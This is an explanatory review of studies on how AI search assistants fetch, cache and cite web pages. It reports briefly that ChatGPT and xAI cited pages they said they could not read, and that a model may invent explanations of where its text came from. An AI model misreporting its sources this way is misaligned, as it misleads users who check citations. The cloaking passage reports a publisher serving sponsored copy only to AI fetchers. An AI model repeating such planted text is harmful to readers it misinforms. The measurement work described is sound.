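| Bare replies | "yes" | a person answering the AI | 134 for seven replies |
| Changes of direction | "what about gemini" | a person asking about an alternative | not stated |
| Conversational questions | "is it free" | a person talking to the AI | 8,834 |
| Tracker prompts | a question ending "my location is usa" | software that monitors AI answers | 2,902 |
| Agent instructions | an order to search and return three results | an automated agent | 2,181 |
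| Pasted text | the column headings of a spreadsheet | a person or a program | 146 for one heading row |
| Other long queries | ten or more words, no other clue | unclear | not stated |

Bare replies such as "yes" are the most convincing evidence. Mohanadasan's site had an average position of 4.5 for "yes", and a site about search marketing has almost no chance of ranking that high for the word in ordinary results. A link inside an AI answer could easily rank that high, because Google gives every link in an AI Overview the position of the whole overview, and Mohanadasan assumes AI Mode follows similar rules. The timing also fits, since the site had no such queries from April to November 2025, a few in December, and then 20 to 30 impressions a month from March 2026. But these replies account for less than 1% of the impressions he collected.

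The conversational questions, by far the largest group with stated figures, are much less certain. Mohanadasan looks for four signs that someone is addressing an assistant: an instruction, background about the user, a pronoun with nothing to refer to (as in "does it work"), and politeness. But his rules also admit any question of ten words or more, and the group's biggest entry seems to have got in that way. That entry, "do ai crawlers like gptbot support content negotiation for markdown", is exactly ten words long and shows none of the four signs. It had 2,998 impressions, a third of the group's total, and no clicks.

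Mohanadasan notes that conversational messages almost never repeat word for word, and suggests testing for repetition in future to tell them from typed searches. His biggest entry would not count as conversational by that test. A program that asks the same question on a schedule would explain it at least as well as a person chatting with AI Mode.

A query's length or wording doesn't prove that it came from an AI assistant. In Search Engine Land's *How to see AI search prompts inside Google Search Console*, Chris Long recommends filtering for queries of ten or more words. He found many that read like prompts but acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that they came from an AI product, since people may have started typing into Google as they would into a chatbot. Short queries can also mislead. "Can you freeze cooked chicken" looks like a question to an assistant but is a normal search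 on a recipe site, as Mohanadasan points out in *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console*, the Search Engine Journal version of his article.

SALT.agency's *Google Search Console follow-up AI interactions in query reports* sorts follow-ups differently, into agreement, requests to continue, thanks, requests for sources, requests to summarise or reformat, and requests for more detail. The agency found only small numbers of follow-ups, which varied between sites with no clear pattern. Its groups overlap with Mohanadasan's mainly in the short replies, where the identification is strongest. The requests for sources suggest that some users do ask where an answer came from, as in one entry from Mohanadasan's data, "you didnt give me the link".

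Google's privacy filter also skews which queries are left to classify. Over 59 days, 57.7% of the impressions on Mohanadasan's site came without any query text. The filter lets "yes" through because thousands of people type it, but it removes a detailed follow-up about one person's situation. Queries that programs send repeatedly seem to get through as well. The tracker prompts and agent instructions together make up a quarter of the impressions in his collection, although he set out to find conversations.

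Most of the bare replies led to an article about the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Nobody could find that article by searching for "yes", so AI Mode must have used the earlier conversation to work out what to look for. Search Console reports the user's reply but not the sub-queries that presumably found the page. In the ChatGPT leak, however, the reported text seems to have been what Google searched for. A site owner could easily miss that the two kinds of entry record different stages of the process, because they look alike in a table of queries.

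### Codes left in published pages

Software doesn't always turn OpenAI's citation markers into links, so identifiers such as turn0search0 can remain in the answer. People sometimes copy them into web pages along with the rest of the text. Dejan's *Using GPT-5 Structured Output Markers to Detect AI-Generated Content Online* reports turn0search21 on several live websites, including on a product page of the retailer BigW.

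OpenAI numbers calls and results from zero, so turn0search21 is the 22nd item from the first call to the search tool. (Dejan once describes turn0search3 as the third result, but under the numbering it explains, it is the fourth.) If the code is genuine, the first call returned at least 22 items, more than the ten links of a traditional results page, and the model cited the 22nd. A code beginning with "turn2" would mean the system had already made two calls. If an author left several codes in one article, a reader could put the calls in order.

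The number 21 doesn't necessarily mean that the page ranked twenty-second in a search engine. Dejan treats a "turn" as a batch of tool calls, and if that is right, one batch could combine the results of several sub-queries. Dejan also lists more than a dozen other types of code, including "click" for a page that the model opened and "forecast" for weather data, but doesn't explain where the list comes from. The "click" type would help an auditor distinguish pages the model opened from those that only appeared in its search results.

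Readers can't find the source from a leftover code alone, because it contains no web address, query or quotation. The same turn0search21 on two websites almost certainly refers to two different pages, and only the records of the original conversations would show which ones. A code might also refer to no page, since models sometimes invent identifiers.

Even one stray code is good evidence that a language model wrote the sentence next to it, though a person may have written the rest of the page. Dejan's description of the code as a fingerprint of GPT-5 is probably too strong, because OpenAI recommends the same format to outside developers, so a code could come from another company's product.

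### Why a query doesn't identify the source of an answer

OpenAI has fixed the fault that Packer found, so nobody can now collect a better sample of those prompts. Google can also change what Search Console shows at any time. Even a complete list of queries would not reveal which pages shaped the answers.

In Mohanadasan's data, for example, an automated agent sent Google the same instructions about 2,160 times over five days in July 2026. The agent was looking up the current weather in Dubai, and its instructions were to search the web, return the three most relevant results and not invent any. Each time, Search Console recorded an impression for Mohanadasan's article about how ChatGPT finds its sources. He presumes that the article, which is about searching the web for sources, matched the agent's instructions rather than its question, much as OpenAI's address had determined who received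 the ChatGPT prompts. The article is very unlikely to have supplied the temperature in Dubai, whatever the agent answered.

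## What captured responses and search logs record

A Search Console report contains queries without the answers they led to. To get both, researchers send an assistant many questions and save each complete response, or ask users for copies of their chat histories. Ideally, each record would have one field listing every page the assistant retrieved and another listing the pages it cited, so researchers could identify pages it retrieved but didn't cite. Several studies have tried this comparison, and their results depend heavily on which fields they used.

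### Source lists from four services

In July 2026, Mehri and colleagues collected responses from four services and looked for such a pair of fields. They used the developer interfaces of Perplexity and Gemini. They bought captures of AI Overviews and the ChatGPT consumer app from a data company, DataForSEO, with ChatGPT set to search the web every time.

| Service | Possible list of retrieved pages | List of cited sources | Responses | Pages in the first list | Of those, not cited |
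|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, developer interface | search_results | citations | 77 | 1,150 | 0 |
| Gemini, developer interface | groundingChunks | chunks linked in groundingSupports | 179 | 741 | 0 |
| Google AI Overviews | none | reference list | 1,710 | 10,125 (in the only list) | not applicable |
| ChatGPT, consumer app | search_results | sources | 180 | 1,481 | 1,476 |

For Perplexity and Gemini, every page in the first list was also a cited source, so the captures contain no example of a page that the system found but did not cite. AI Overviews has only one list, so the same comparison is not possible.

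ChatGPT's captured responses cited 604 pages, but only 5 of them appear among the 1,481 search results recorded with those responses. The other 1,476 results were not cited, and ChatGPT didn't choose all its sources from the recorded results. Mehri and colleagues think the search-results field probably holds the visible results of a single search. The other 599 cited pages came from searches that the capture doesn't include, or from no search at all.

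ChatGPT cited 5 of the 1,481 listed search results, or about 0.3%. An analyst who trusted the field names could instead divide 604 by 1,481 and report that ChatGPT cites 41% of what it finds. Neither figure is its real citation rate, because the captures don't record how many pages it retrieved.

Mehri and colleagues have a commercial stake in the subject because their company sells citation measurements. They haven't released the captures, so nobody else can check their counts. The findings could hurt anyone who sells citation counts, which makes them somewhat more credible, but a company with stricter methods than its rivals also benefits if ordinary counts look unreliable.

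### Why the list may depend on the answer

Mehri and colleagues think the system produces these source lists together with the answer. Suppose an assistant retrieves twelve pages about weeds, one of them about corn gluten meal. If the answer doesn't mention corn gluten meal, the source list will omit that page because it supports no sentence in the answer. A researcher who sees only the list can't tell that the assistant retrieved it. If a later step looks for pages that match the finished text, the list could also include pages the model never read.

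Comparisons among the listed pages can also mislead. Suppose a page is listed if the model read it before writing or if it closely matches the finished answer. Every listed page that the model didn't read must then be a close match, while the pages it did read include good and poor matches. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that the pages the model had read resembled the answer less, and might conclude that reading a page has little influence on the answer. But the difference could come entirely from how pages get onto the list, an effect statisticians call collider bias.

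Mehri and colleagues work out the size of the error in a simplified case. Let β be the true effect of retrieving a page on some outcome, such as whether the answer quotes it. Let γ be the effect of the answer's own features, such as its length, on the same outcome. Retrieval and those features contribute equally to a page's place on the list, along with random noise of variance σ². A researcher whose analysis holds a page's place on the list constant will then estimate

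β − γ / (1 + σ²)

instead of β. With β = 0.5, γ = 1 and no noise, the estimate is −0.5, so retrieval appears to make a quotation less likely when it really makes one more likely. A larger sample doesn't reduce the error. Extracting the list more accurately makes it worse, because the error is largest when σ² is zero.

Mehri and colleagues present this account as a hypothesis, and their evidence doesn't establish it. Perplexity may simply copy all its search results into the citations field, in which case the two lists would match regardless of what the answer contained. Perplexity's responses listed 15 pages on average, which seems a lot for a list tailored to an answer. Testing questions with many search results but a very narrow answer could help settle the matter, but Mehri and colleagues haven't done this.

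They had planned a larger study on the assumption that Perplexity's search_results field held everything it had retrieved. They meant to compare that field with Google's reference list on matched questions to estimate how much a displayed list depends on presentation choices rather than on what was retrieved. They withdrew the design after finding that the field matched Perplexity's citations exactly in every response. Their earlier study had noted this match as a limitation, but later internal documents omitted the limitation and cited the study as proof that Perplexity provided a retrieval field.

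A small pilot used existing data on 18 questions. Websites that ChatGPT both listed and cited were 28 percentage points more likely to appear in AI Overviews than similarly ranked sites that it listed but didn't cite. This may be because similar answers led to similar source lists, or because the two services found the same pages. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How many sub-queries a response exposes

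Mehri and colleagues also counted the sub-queries in their captures. Ninety ChatGPT responses, from 30 questions asked three times each, included a list of sub-queries. The list had one entry in 85 responses, two in 4 and three in 1. Of the 179 Gemini responses, 108 exposed no sub-queries, 10 exposed one, 54 two and 7 three. The researchers treat these counts as minimums because the exposed searches account for few of ChatGPT's cited pages.

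Chat histories contain more, sometimes including the assistant's sub-queries. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 613 people who requested their chat histories under their European legal right to a copy of their personal data. The participants donated 171,264 conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Where the histories included sub-queries, ChatGPT had issued an average of 3.07 per user message, Claude 1.80 and Grok 4.55. ChatGPT often sent several at once, while Claude sent one and processed the results before sending the next.

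The number of sub-queries also depends on what people ask. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, examined 80 real user prompts and found ChatGPT sub-queries for only 20 of them, with an average of 2.10 each. Sub-queries appeared for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and Tannenbaum also works for a company that measures AI visibility. Still, most scraped ChatGPT responses show one sub-query while the donated histories average three, probably in part because the scraped responses are incomplete.

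### Pages visited but not cited

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the subtraction to accuse AI companies of using publishers' work without crediting it. They analysed 13,929 answers from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers dated from March and April 2025 and came from eleven search models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

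Their measure, the attribution gap, is the number of different pages in the search log minus the number of different pages cited in the text. A citation can be a web address or a numbered reference, but they exclude numbered references that lead nowhere and addresses that don't appear in the log.

| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
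| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Because two models answered each question, Strauss and colleagues also estimated how many extra citations a model gave for each extra page in its log. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, and versions of Perplexity's Sonar spanned that range. The researchers infer that the gap depends on design choices, since performance differed so much among one company's models.

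The gap counts every page in the log as one the model read and found relevant. Strauss and colleagues warn that the logs, especially OpenAI's, may be missing pages. They couldn't find 7% of GPT-4o's citations in its logs, and they suspect that OpenAI removed entries or that the model cited pages it remembered from training. They think GPT-4o's gap is most likely zero because its log was trimmed to little more than the pages the model cites.

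### Whether the 2026 findings undermine the attribution gap

The donated histories support the suspicion that the LMArena logs for OpenAI were incomplete. GPT-4o cited only 17.5% of the pages that its searches returned there, whereas in the LMArena logs it seemed to cite nearly all of them. The ChatGPT app and the developer interface may search differently, but such a large gap is hard to explain that way alone.

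The 7% of citations missing from the logs is weaker evidence of trimming. Amani and colleagues found that 7.3% of GPT-4o's citations were also missing from the donated logs, even though those logs contain many uncited pages. The model probably generated many of these links from its training data, since most of ChatGPT's unlogged citations lead to Wikipedia, whose addresses are easy to reproduce. The missing share fell to 0.1% with GPT-5.2.

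Across all ChatGPT models in the donated histories, 159,580 of 168,510 cited pages (95%) appear in the logged search results. Mehri and colleagues found that fewer than 1% did in the responses they scraped. Their warning about ChatGPT's search results therefore applies to data scraped from the app. Users' own data exports log the results much more fully. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the nearly 1.2 million results logged in the donated histories.

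Exported chat histories may also be incomplete. The donated Grok histories contain citations for only 1.8% of search results, but when Amani and colleagues sent prompts to Grok 4.3 through its developer interface, it cited 25.5% of them. The difference may come partly from the different models and prompts, but Grok's exports may also leave out links that users saw.

The 2026 findings cast more doubt on the figures for Perplexity and Gemini. For Perplexity, Strauss and colleagues count a listed page as uncited if the text doesn't refer to it, while Mehri and colleagues count it as cited if it appears in the citations field, so the two studies can classify the same page differently. Gemini's 92% may have a similar cause, because an answer whose links are all in Google's separate grounding record would have none in its text.

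For these two services, the attribution gap is a reasonable count of listed pages that no sentence cites, which matters to a reader who wants to check a sentence. It is poor evidence of how many pages the model read without crediting them, because the model may not have read some of the listed pages. The services may also have changed their fields between the two studies.

Even a complete log of search results doesn't show which pages the model read. Amani and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by splitting answers into separate claims and having language models judge whether the text of the cited and uncited pages supported each one. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the answer didn't cite.

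They take this as a sign that credit may be missing. But ChatGPT's searches returned 28 pages per response on average, and a widely known fact will often appear on at least one of them even if the model learned it in training. The judges were also checked on only 30 examples. They agreed with the majority of three human readers on 93% of these, but the readers agreed with one another only 78% of the time.

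### Asking the same question again

All these counts vary when someone repeats a question. The overlap between two source lists is usually measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items the lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If an assistant answers the lawn question twice and cites four websites each time, with two in common, there are six distinct sites and the index is 2/6, or 0.33. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

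Mehri and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same 100 questions three times on each of 12 occasions over six days in July 2026. When a question was repeated on the same occasion, the lists of cited websites had a mean overlap index of 0.30, which means that two lists of equal length would share slightly less than half of their sites. The index was also 0.30 between occasions on the same day and 0.28 between days, so waiting made little difference. Differences between repeats on the same occasion accounted for 66% of the variance in whether a site appeared, and differences between days and occasions accounted for less than 4%.

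Sielinski, who works at another company in the field, compared runs over nine days. The median index was 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's search, depending on the topic, 0.29 to 0.31 for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity. Between 6% and 9% of pairs of OpenAI answers shared no cited websites.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) found more agreement in *Ask Again*. They sent each of 200 prompts 50 times, usually within minutes, to three consumer websites with the location set to Germany or the United States. The mean index was 0.54 for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.85 for Perplexity. The Perplexity figure covers every source shown, because the captures don't mark which ones the answer cites. Mehri and colleagues got 0.30 for ChatGPT in the same month, but the two teams used different questions and different scraping companies. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had also chosen most of their prompts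 partly because the answers should be stable over time. An overlap figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the questions and the capture method behind it.

Sub-queries vary as well. Perplexity used the same search query for all 50 repetitions in 298 of 400 sets, but ChatGPT did so in only 2. When two ChatGPT answers had the same query and cited the same websites, the lists of items they recommended or named still differed, with a similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.77 when the query was the same but the cited websites differed. Much of the variation must come from something other than the recorded queries and sources. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues can't say whether it arises when ChatGPT writes the answer or in parts of the search that the captures miss.

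For AI Overviews, Mehri and colleagues report that about two thirds of the pages cited in one answer appeared again in a second answer on the same day. This measure gives higher figures than the Jaccard index. If two lists of six pages share four, two thirds of the first list reappears, but the index is 4/8, or 0.5. Pages cited on each of the first three collection days were also cited on the last day 82% of the time, compared with 15% for pages cited on only one of the three.

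One captured answer can prove that a service displayed a certain source for a certain question on one occasion. It can also prove that a particular citation failed to support a particular sentence, if the auditor saved the page. It proves very little about a source that is missing. If a site appears in a share p of answers, the chance of missing it k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, assuming the requests are independent. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest value of p that the absences leave plausible:

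p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

A site missing from one captured answer could still appear in up to 95% of the service's answers, and a site missing from three could still appear in up to 63%. A site that appears in a single captured answer could be one that the service shows in only 5% of its answers.

### Why studies disagree about the number of citations

Published averages for citations per answer differ even more than the overlap figures do. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed 651 queries from June to September 2026, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) compared four services. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) analysed a public collection of answers to 602 prompts.

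| Source | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 5 | median |
| Sielinski | 5–7 | 36–40 | 19–22 | medians for three topics |
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.3 | mean |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 14.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 | mean |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6.9 | 12.1 | 16.4 | mean |

OpenAI's product cites the most sources in one row and the fewest in two others. Differences in dates and questions explain some of this variation, and the Google column mixes Gemini with AI Overviews. For Perplexity, the method of capture or the definition of a citation probably matters more. *What Drives AI Citations?* counted linked addresses in the answer and found none in 96% of Perplexity's answers, although users normally see citations in them.

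### How much a cited page shapes the wording

An answer may take several sentences from one cited page and nothing from another. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the difference by comparing answers with the text of 18,151 cited pages. They gave each page an influence score:

influence = 0.20R + 0.15E + 0.20P + 0.25S + 0.20W

R is the number of references to the page divided by three, capped at 1. E is higher when the first reference comes earlier, and P is the share of the answer's paragraphs that the page covers. S measures similarity in vocabulary, giving more weight to distinctive words, and W is the average overlap in two-word and three-word sequences.

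For example, an answer might refer to a page twice, first a fifth of the way through, with the page covering one paragraph out of four. If S is 0.30 and W is 0.04, the page's score is 0.133 + 0.120 + 0.050 + 0.075 + 0.008, or about 0.39. Only the last two terms, which total 0.083, concern wording. Most of the page's "influence" comes from the position and number of its links.

ChatGPT's cited pages had a mean score of 0.27, against 0.06 for both Google and Perplexity. Zhang and colleagues infer that ChatGPT cites fewer pages but uses them more deeply. Under their formula, however, a page with even one reference in the text scores at least 0.067. The median score was 0.052 for Google and 0.033 for Perplexity, so at least half of the pages cited by each of these two services had no recorded reference in the text. The difference in mean scores may largely reflect whether a service puts links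 in its sentences or in a separate list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that how citations were displayed and how their software read the answers could have contributed.

The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of pages. The highest-scoring quarter of pages averaged 1,943 words, and the lowest-scoring quarter averaged 170. Pages with numbers, definitions or comparisons scored higher than pages without them, while a question-and-answer format made almost no difference. Encyclopedia pages had an average score of 0.21 and news pages 0.07, but ChatGPT's higher scores would raise the encyclopedia average if it cites encyclopedias more often than the other services do. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a stand-in for influence that can't establish cause. Two texts about dandelions can share the words "selective herbicide" even if neither is the source of the other.

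Tannenbaum examined whether an answer is more likely to name a brand when it cites the brand's own website. The comparison used repeated runs of the same question in which no sub-query named the brand. Answers that cited the brand's site were 40 percentage points more likely to name the brand with OpenAI's models, and 49 points more likely with Gemini. The cited page may have led the system to name the brand, or the system may have chosen the brand first and then linked to its website. Tannenbaum doesn't claim to know which happened.

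## Tests with web pages the experimenter controls

A captured response contains only what the assistant's maker chose to include. Researchers who run their own website can also read the server's log, which records every request for a page. They can add to a page information that could not have been in any model's training data, or change the page at a known minute, and then check whether either one shows up in the answer.

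### Codes in the page and tags in the address

Chen and colleagues ran such tests between September and November 2026 on the developer interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a few on Google's, and on ten consumer apps. A typical test page holds two kilobytes of ordinary prose and a random-looking code. The researchers compute the code from the page's identifier and a secret, so a model can't guess it or remember it from training. The page's address ends in a tag reserved for one service. The researchers ask that service to fetch the address and quote the code. A correct code in the answer shows that text from the page reached the model, and the tag in the web server's log identifies the service that requested the page.

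The tags were essential for identifying requests from xAI, whose fetcher presents itself as an ordinary web browser on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question and used 7,774 different network addresses over the study. Without the tags, a site owner would probably mistake those requests for human visits.

To find out whether a service keeps copies of pages, the researchers ask it about the same page twice. The second time, they ask for a different code that wasn't in the first answer, and they may use another customer's account. If the service answers correctly and the log shows no new request, it must have kept the page itself, not just its first answer.

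Every question named the page to open, whereas people usually ask about a subject and let the assistant choose the pages. The results therefore describe what a service does after selecting a page to read. Both test websites were also new, and services may treat established sites differently.

### Text that never reaches the model

Chen and colleagues found xAI's half-megabyte reading limit by placing five codes at different depths in long documents. OpenAI and Anthropic returned all five codes from pages of up to two megabytes, while xAI downloaded every page in full but returned only the codes that came before the limit. The median homepage in the study was 158 kilobytes, so the limit matters mainly for very long documents.

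OpenAI's fetcher downloaded files in Markdown (a simple text format), XML, CSV and Word format and then reported that it couldn't read them. It rejected them because of their type labels, not their content. When the researchers served the same file under five type labels, OpenAI's fetcher read it when it was labeled as plain text or a web page but rejected it under the other three. Anthropic and xAI accepted all five.

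No service returned text from inside a page's script blocks, even when that text was readable. Many sites put machine-readable descriptions of their content in these blocks, and about 40% of the popular homepages the team checked had them. In all these cases, the server's log records a successful delivery even though some or all of the text never reached the model.

### How old the stored copies are

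In every completed trial of their developer interfaces, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question using a page they had fetched for another customer. Among the apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat also did this every time. Gemini reused a page only for the same user, Grok was inconsistent, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for every question.

Website owners can attach an instruction to a page that limits how long a copy may be reused. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings, and none affected OpenAI or xAI. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic began refetching test pages that carried the strictest instruction, "no-store". But for a public page with the same instruction, from the US standards agency NIST, it mostly answered from a copy more than ten days old.

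The researchers measured the delay in two ways. They changed their own pages and later asked the assistants about them again. They also asked for public figures that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, so they could tell from the number in an answer how old the information was.

| Service | When answers began to reflect a changed test page | Typical delay for public figures |
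|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | after about 30 minutes | about 1 hour |
| xAI | after a day or more | about 8 hours |
| Anthropic | after a day or more | about 11 hours |
| Google | not tested | close to zero |

Ordinary web pages are harder to use for testing, because a wrong quotation may come from an old copy of the page or from the model quoting the wrong lines. Anthropic's interface avoids this problem by reporting when it fetched each page. In a test with 90 homepages that change often, the copy used for the answer was over an hour old in 65% of cases and over a week old in 7%.

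Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns developers that the tool may not return the latest version of a page. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes how Claude mistook an outdated copy of the documentation for the current one when a writer wanted to try a feature that Slack had recently added.

### A citation to a page that has changed

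The timings in this invented example match what Chen and colleagues measured for OpenAI. A garden supplier tells owners on its web page to keep pets off a sprayed lawn for 2 hours, and at 9:10 it corrects this to 24 hours. Four people ask about the page.

| Time | Event | On the page | In the answer | New request in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ana asks | 2 hours | 2 hours | yes |
| 9:10 | the supplier corrects the page | 24 hours | | |
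| 9:20 | Ben asks | 24 hours | 2 hours | no |
| 9:45 | Carla asks | 24 hours | 2 hours, in about 60% of such cases | yes |
| 9:50 | Dev asks | 24 hours | probably 24 hours | no |

Ben follows the link and finds that the page contradicts the answer. The assistant reported the 9:00 version correctly, but an auditor would count the citation as unsupported and lower the assistant's citation precision. Saving the page when Ben asked wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant's copy is 20 minutes older. The auditor would need the text that the service held. Of the interfaces that Chen and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's returned that text with the time of the fetch. A change to the page can also hide a real error. If the assistant had misread the page at 9:00 and told Ana 24 hours, anyone who checked after 9:10 would have found the claim supported.

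Carla's case is stranger. OpenAI fetches the corrected page during her question but will more likely than not still give her the old figure. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tool answers from the copy it already has and refreshes that copy for the next question, so Carla's request would update the answer Dev gets. Outdated answers used about a third less input text than updated ones and arrived sooner, as if the model had read no new page. One outdated answer showed a stray internal identifier beside the code from the old version of the page, although the server had just delivered the new version. The researchers can't see inside OpenAI's tool and call their explanation a guess, but the outdated answers are well documented.

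### When a fetch fails

Services also store failures. Chen and colleagues let a page return an error during the first question, repaired it, and asked again. In roughly 11 hours of observation, Anthropic never requested the repaired page, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. OpenAI sent no request for about 25 minutes, then fetched the working page, but in 70% of trials its answer still quoted the old error. xAI detected the repair promptly after a temporary fault or a refusal, but not after a "page not found" error. An assistant may therefore tell a reader that a page is down when the link works.

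A citation doesn't prove that the fetch succeeded, either. In the test with 90 homepages, xAI attached a citation to nearly every answer, yet in 46% of its answers it said it couldn't read the page. OpenAI also cited pages it said it couldn't read.

### Pages that differ for assistants and people

A reader who checks a citation assumes that the website showed the assistant the same page. Some sites show automated visitors something else, a practice known as cloaking. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray measured how common this is by controlling the visitor instead of the page. In October 2026 they requested pages from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains and got usable results for 4,705 distinct sites. Some requests identified the visitor as the Chrome browser. Others were identical except that they gave the name of an AI fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User.

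Pages also change from one minute to the next, as headlines and advertisements rotate. The team therefore requested each page as Chrome three times within a minute or two, and counted a difference only if it was larger than the differences among the Chrome copies. This correction reduced the share of sites that seemed to alter their pages for Chrome itself from 7.2% to 0.9%. The method also detected 97% of the changes that the team planted in test pages.

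The visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and a different page on 5%. Most of the page differences had little to do with AI. A visitor with a made-up bot name received a different page on 2.9% of sites, often because the site sends a shorter or simpler version to any visitor that isn't a browser. Using an AI bot's name raised that share by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

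Sites probably refuse real assistants less often than these results suggest, because the researchers' requests didn't come from the AI companies' own network addresses. When the researchers asked Anthropic's fetcher to open 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it, it retrieved 77% and declined to open 14%, and the sites blocked only 2%. The researchers didn't run this check on OpenAI's fetcher.

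Text written for AI systems and withheld from browsers appeared on only four sites. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one served a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored copy to the pages it served to every visitor that identified itself as an AI system. Browsers and a visitor identifying itself as Google's crawler did not receive that copy. An assistant could repeat a claim from it and cite the article, but a reader who opened the article would not find the claim there. The count could be too low, since a site might serve such text only to visitors from an AI company's real IP addresses. The method also can't detect changes confined to images.

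Altered pages are uncommon, but they have a large effect on answers. Chen, Chen and Karray had six open models answer questions from the browser's copy and from the AI visitor's copy, and a judge model decided whether a user would get materially different information. After subtracting the differences between two browser copies, the answers differed for 31% to 60% of pages with replaced text and 61% to 78% of shortened pages. If a cited page lacks the claim, a stored copy or a mistake by the model is still a much more likely explanation than cloaking.

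### Answers from Google's result snippets

An assistant can also cite a page it has never opened, if a search engine's short extract gave it enough to write a sentence. Solis (2025), a consultant in search engine optimisation, tested this in *Confirmed* with a new page on her own website that listed four software tools. She asked ChatGPT about the page as its status in the search engines changed.

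ChatGPT couldn't find the page before Google or Microsoft's Bing had indexed it, or when Google's Search Console listed it as indexed but the public results didn't yet show it. A few hours later the page appeared in Google's results but not in Bing's. ChatGPT's answer then named one of the four tools and included a note that only a snippet of the page was available. The text matched Google's snippet. By 25 July Bing had also indexed the page, with its own snippet, but ChatGPT's new extract matched a different Google snippet.

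The timing is the strongest evidence here. ChatGPT's account of where it got the text is much weaker evidence, because a model can generate a false explanation of its own behaviour. The second snippet was the summary that the page supplies to search engines, so any system that had read the page could have produced it. Solis tested one page and published no server log, so it's unclear whether some other program had collected the text.

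Packer had inferred from the Search Console leak that someone was running ChatGPT's searches on Google. A hidden page can test this more directly. Search Engine Roundtable reported that in July 2025 Abhishek Iyer invented a nonsense word, put it on a page that no other page linked to, and submitted that page only to Google. ChatGPT could soon define the word. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT is using Google Search, multiple tests suggest* reported a similar result from the marketing site Backlinko. Unlike Solis's list of real tools, a newly invented word could not have come from ChatGPT's training data.

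Search Engine World's *No evidence to support OpenAI is using Google for general search* objects that ChatGPT may use Google only when its other sources return nothing. A hidden page with an invented word creates that situation, so these tests can show that Google's results reach ChatGPT but not how often. Ong analysed 118,931 sub-queries for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, and concluded in *Is ChatGPT Really Powered by Google?* that ChatGPT uses several sources.

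ChatGPT can also get Google's results through another company. Palazzolo reports in *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity* that OpenAI is a customer of SerpApi, which scrapes Google's results and sells the data. The hidden-page tests date from the summer of 2025, and OpenAI may have changed its suppliers since. ChatGPT's searches vary so much from run to run that one failed repeat of a test wouldn't prove OpenAI had changed suppliers.

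### What a request in the log establishes

Site owners who don't tag their page addresses have to identify assistants by the names in their server logs. OpenAI says its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, may visit a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and it publishes the network addresses the fetcher uses. Anyone can send requests under that name, so site owners need to check the network address to confirm that a visit came from ChatGPT.

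Duane Forrester's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* (Search Engine Journal) describes two weeks of logs from a new website. Of 33 requests that named an AI assistant's live fetcher, only 6 came from an address published by the assistant's operator. Some of the others were for files that hold passwords. Forrester, who sells a related product, warns that the sample is too small to generalise from.

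The results were different in a much larger log. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied four weeks of traffic to Glasp, a site they run that has separate pages for many YouTube videos. About half of the requests naming ChatGPT-User failed their network provider's check, but nearly all of these came from the expected network and seemed to be second log entries for genuine fetches. Only 1% of all requests under that name came from networks the researchers didn't associate with OpenAI. Treating every failed check as an impostor would therefore have greatly overcounted impostors, and counting every entry would have given about twice the real number of fetches. No requests naming Perplexity's live fetcher passed the check.

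A verified log entry shows that the company's software requested a certain page at a certain time, and the status code shows whether the server delivered it. The log doesn't record what happened to the text afterwards. OpenAI may have discarded the file because of its type label, or answered from the older copy, as it probably did for Carla.

A missing log entry proves even less. On Glasp, about two-thirds of the visitors who came from AI assistants arrived on pages with no verified fetch during the four weeks. The assistants may have relied on older copies or search results, and some live fetches by Claude and Perplexity may have gone unverified. In the invented case, Ben's and Dev's answers both depend on the supplier's page but leave no entry in its log.

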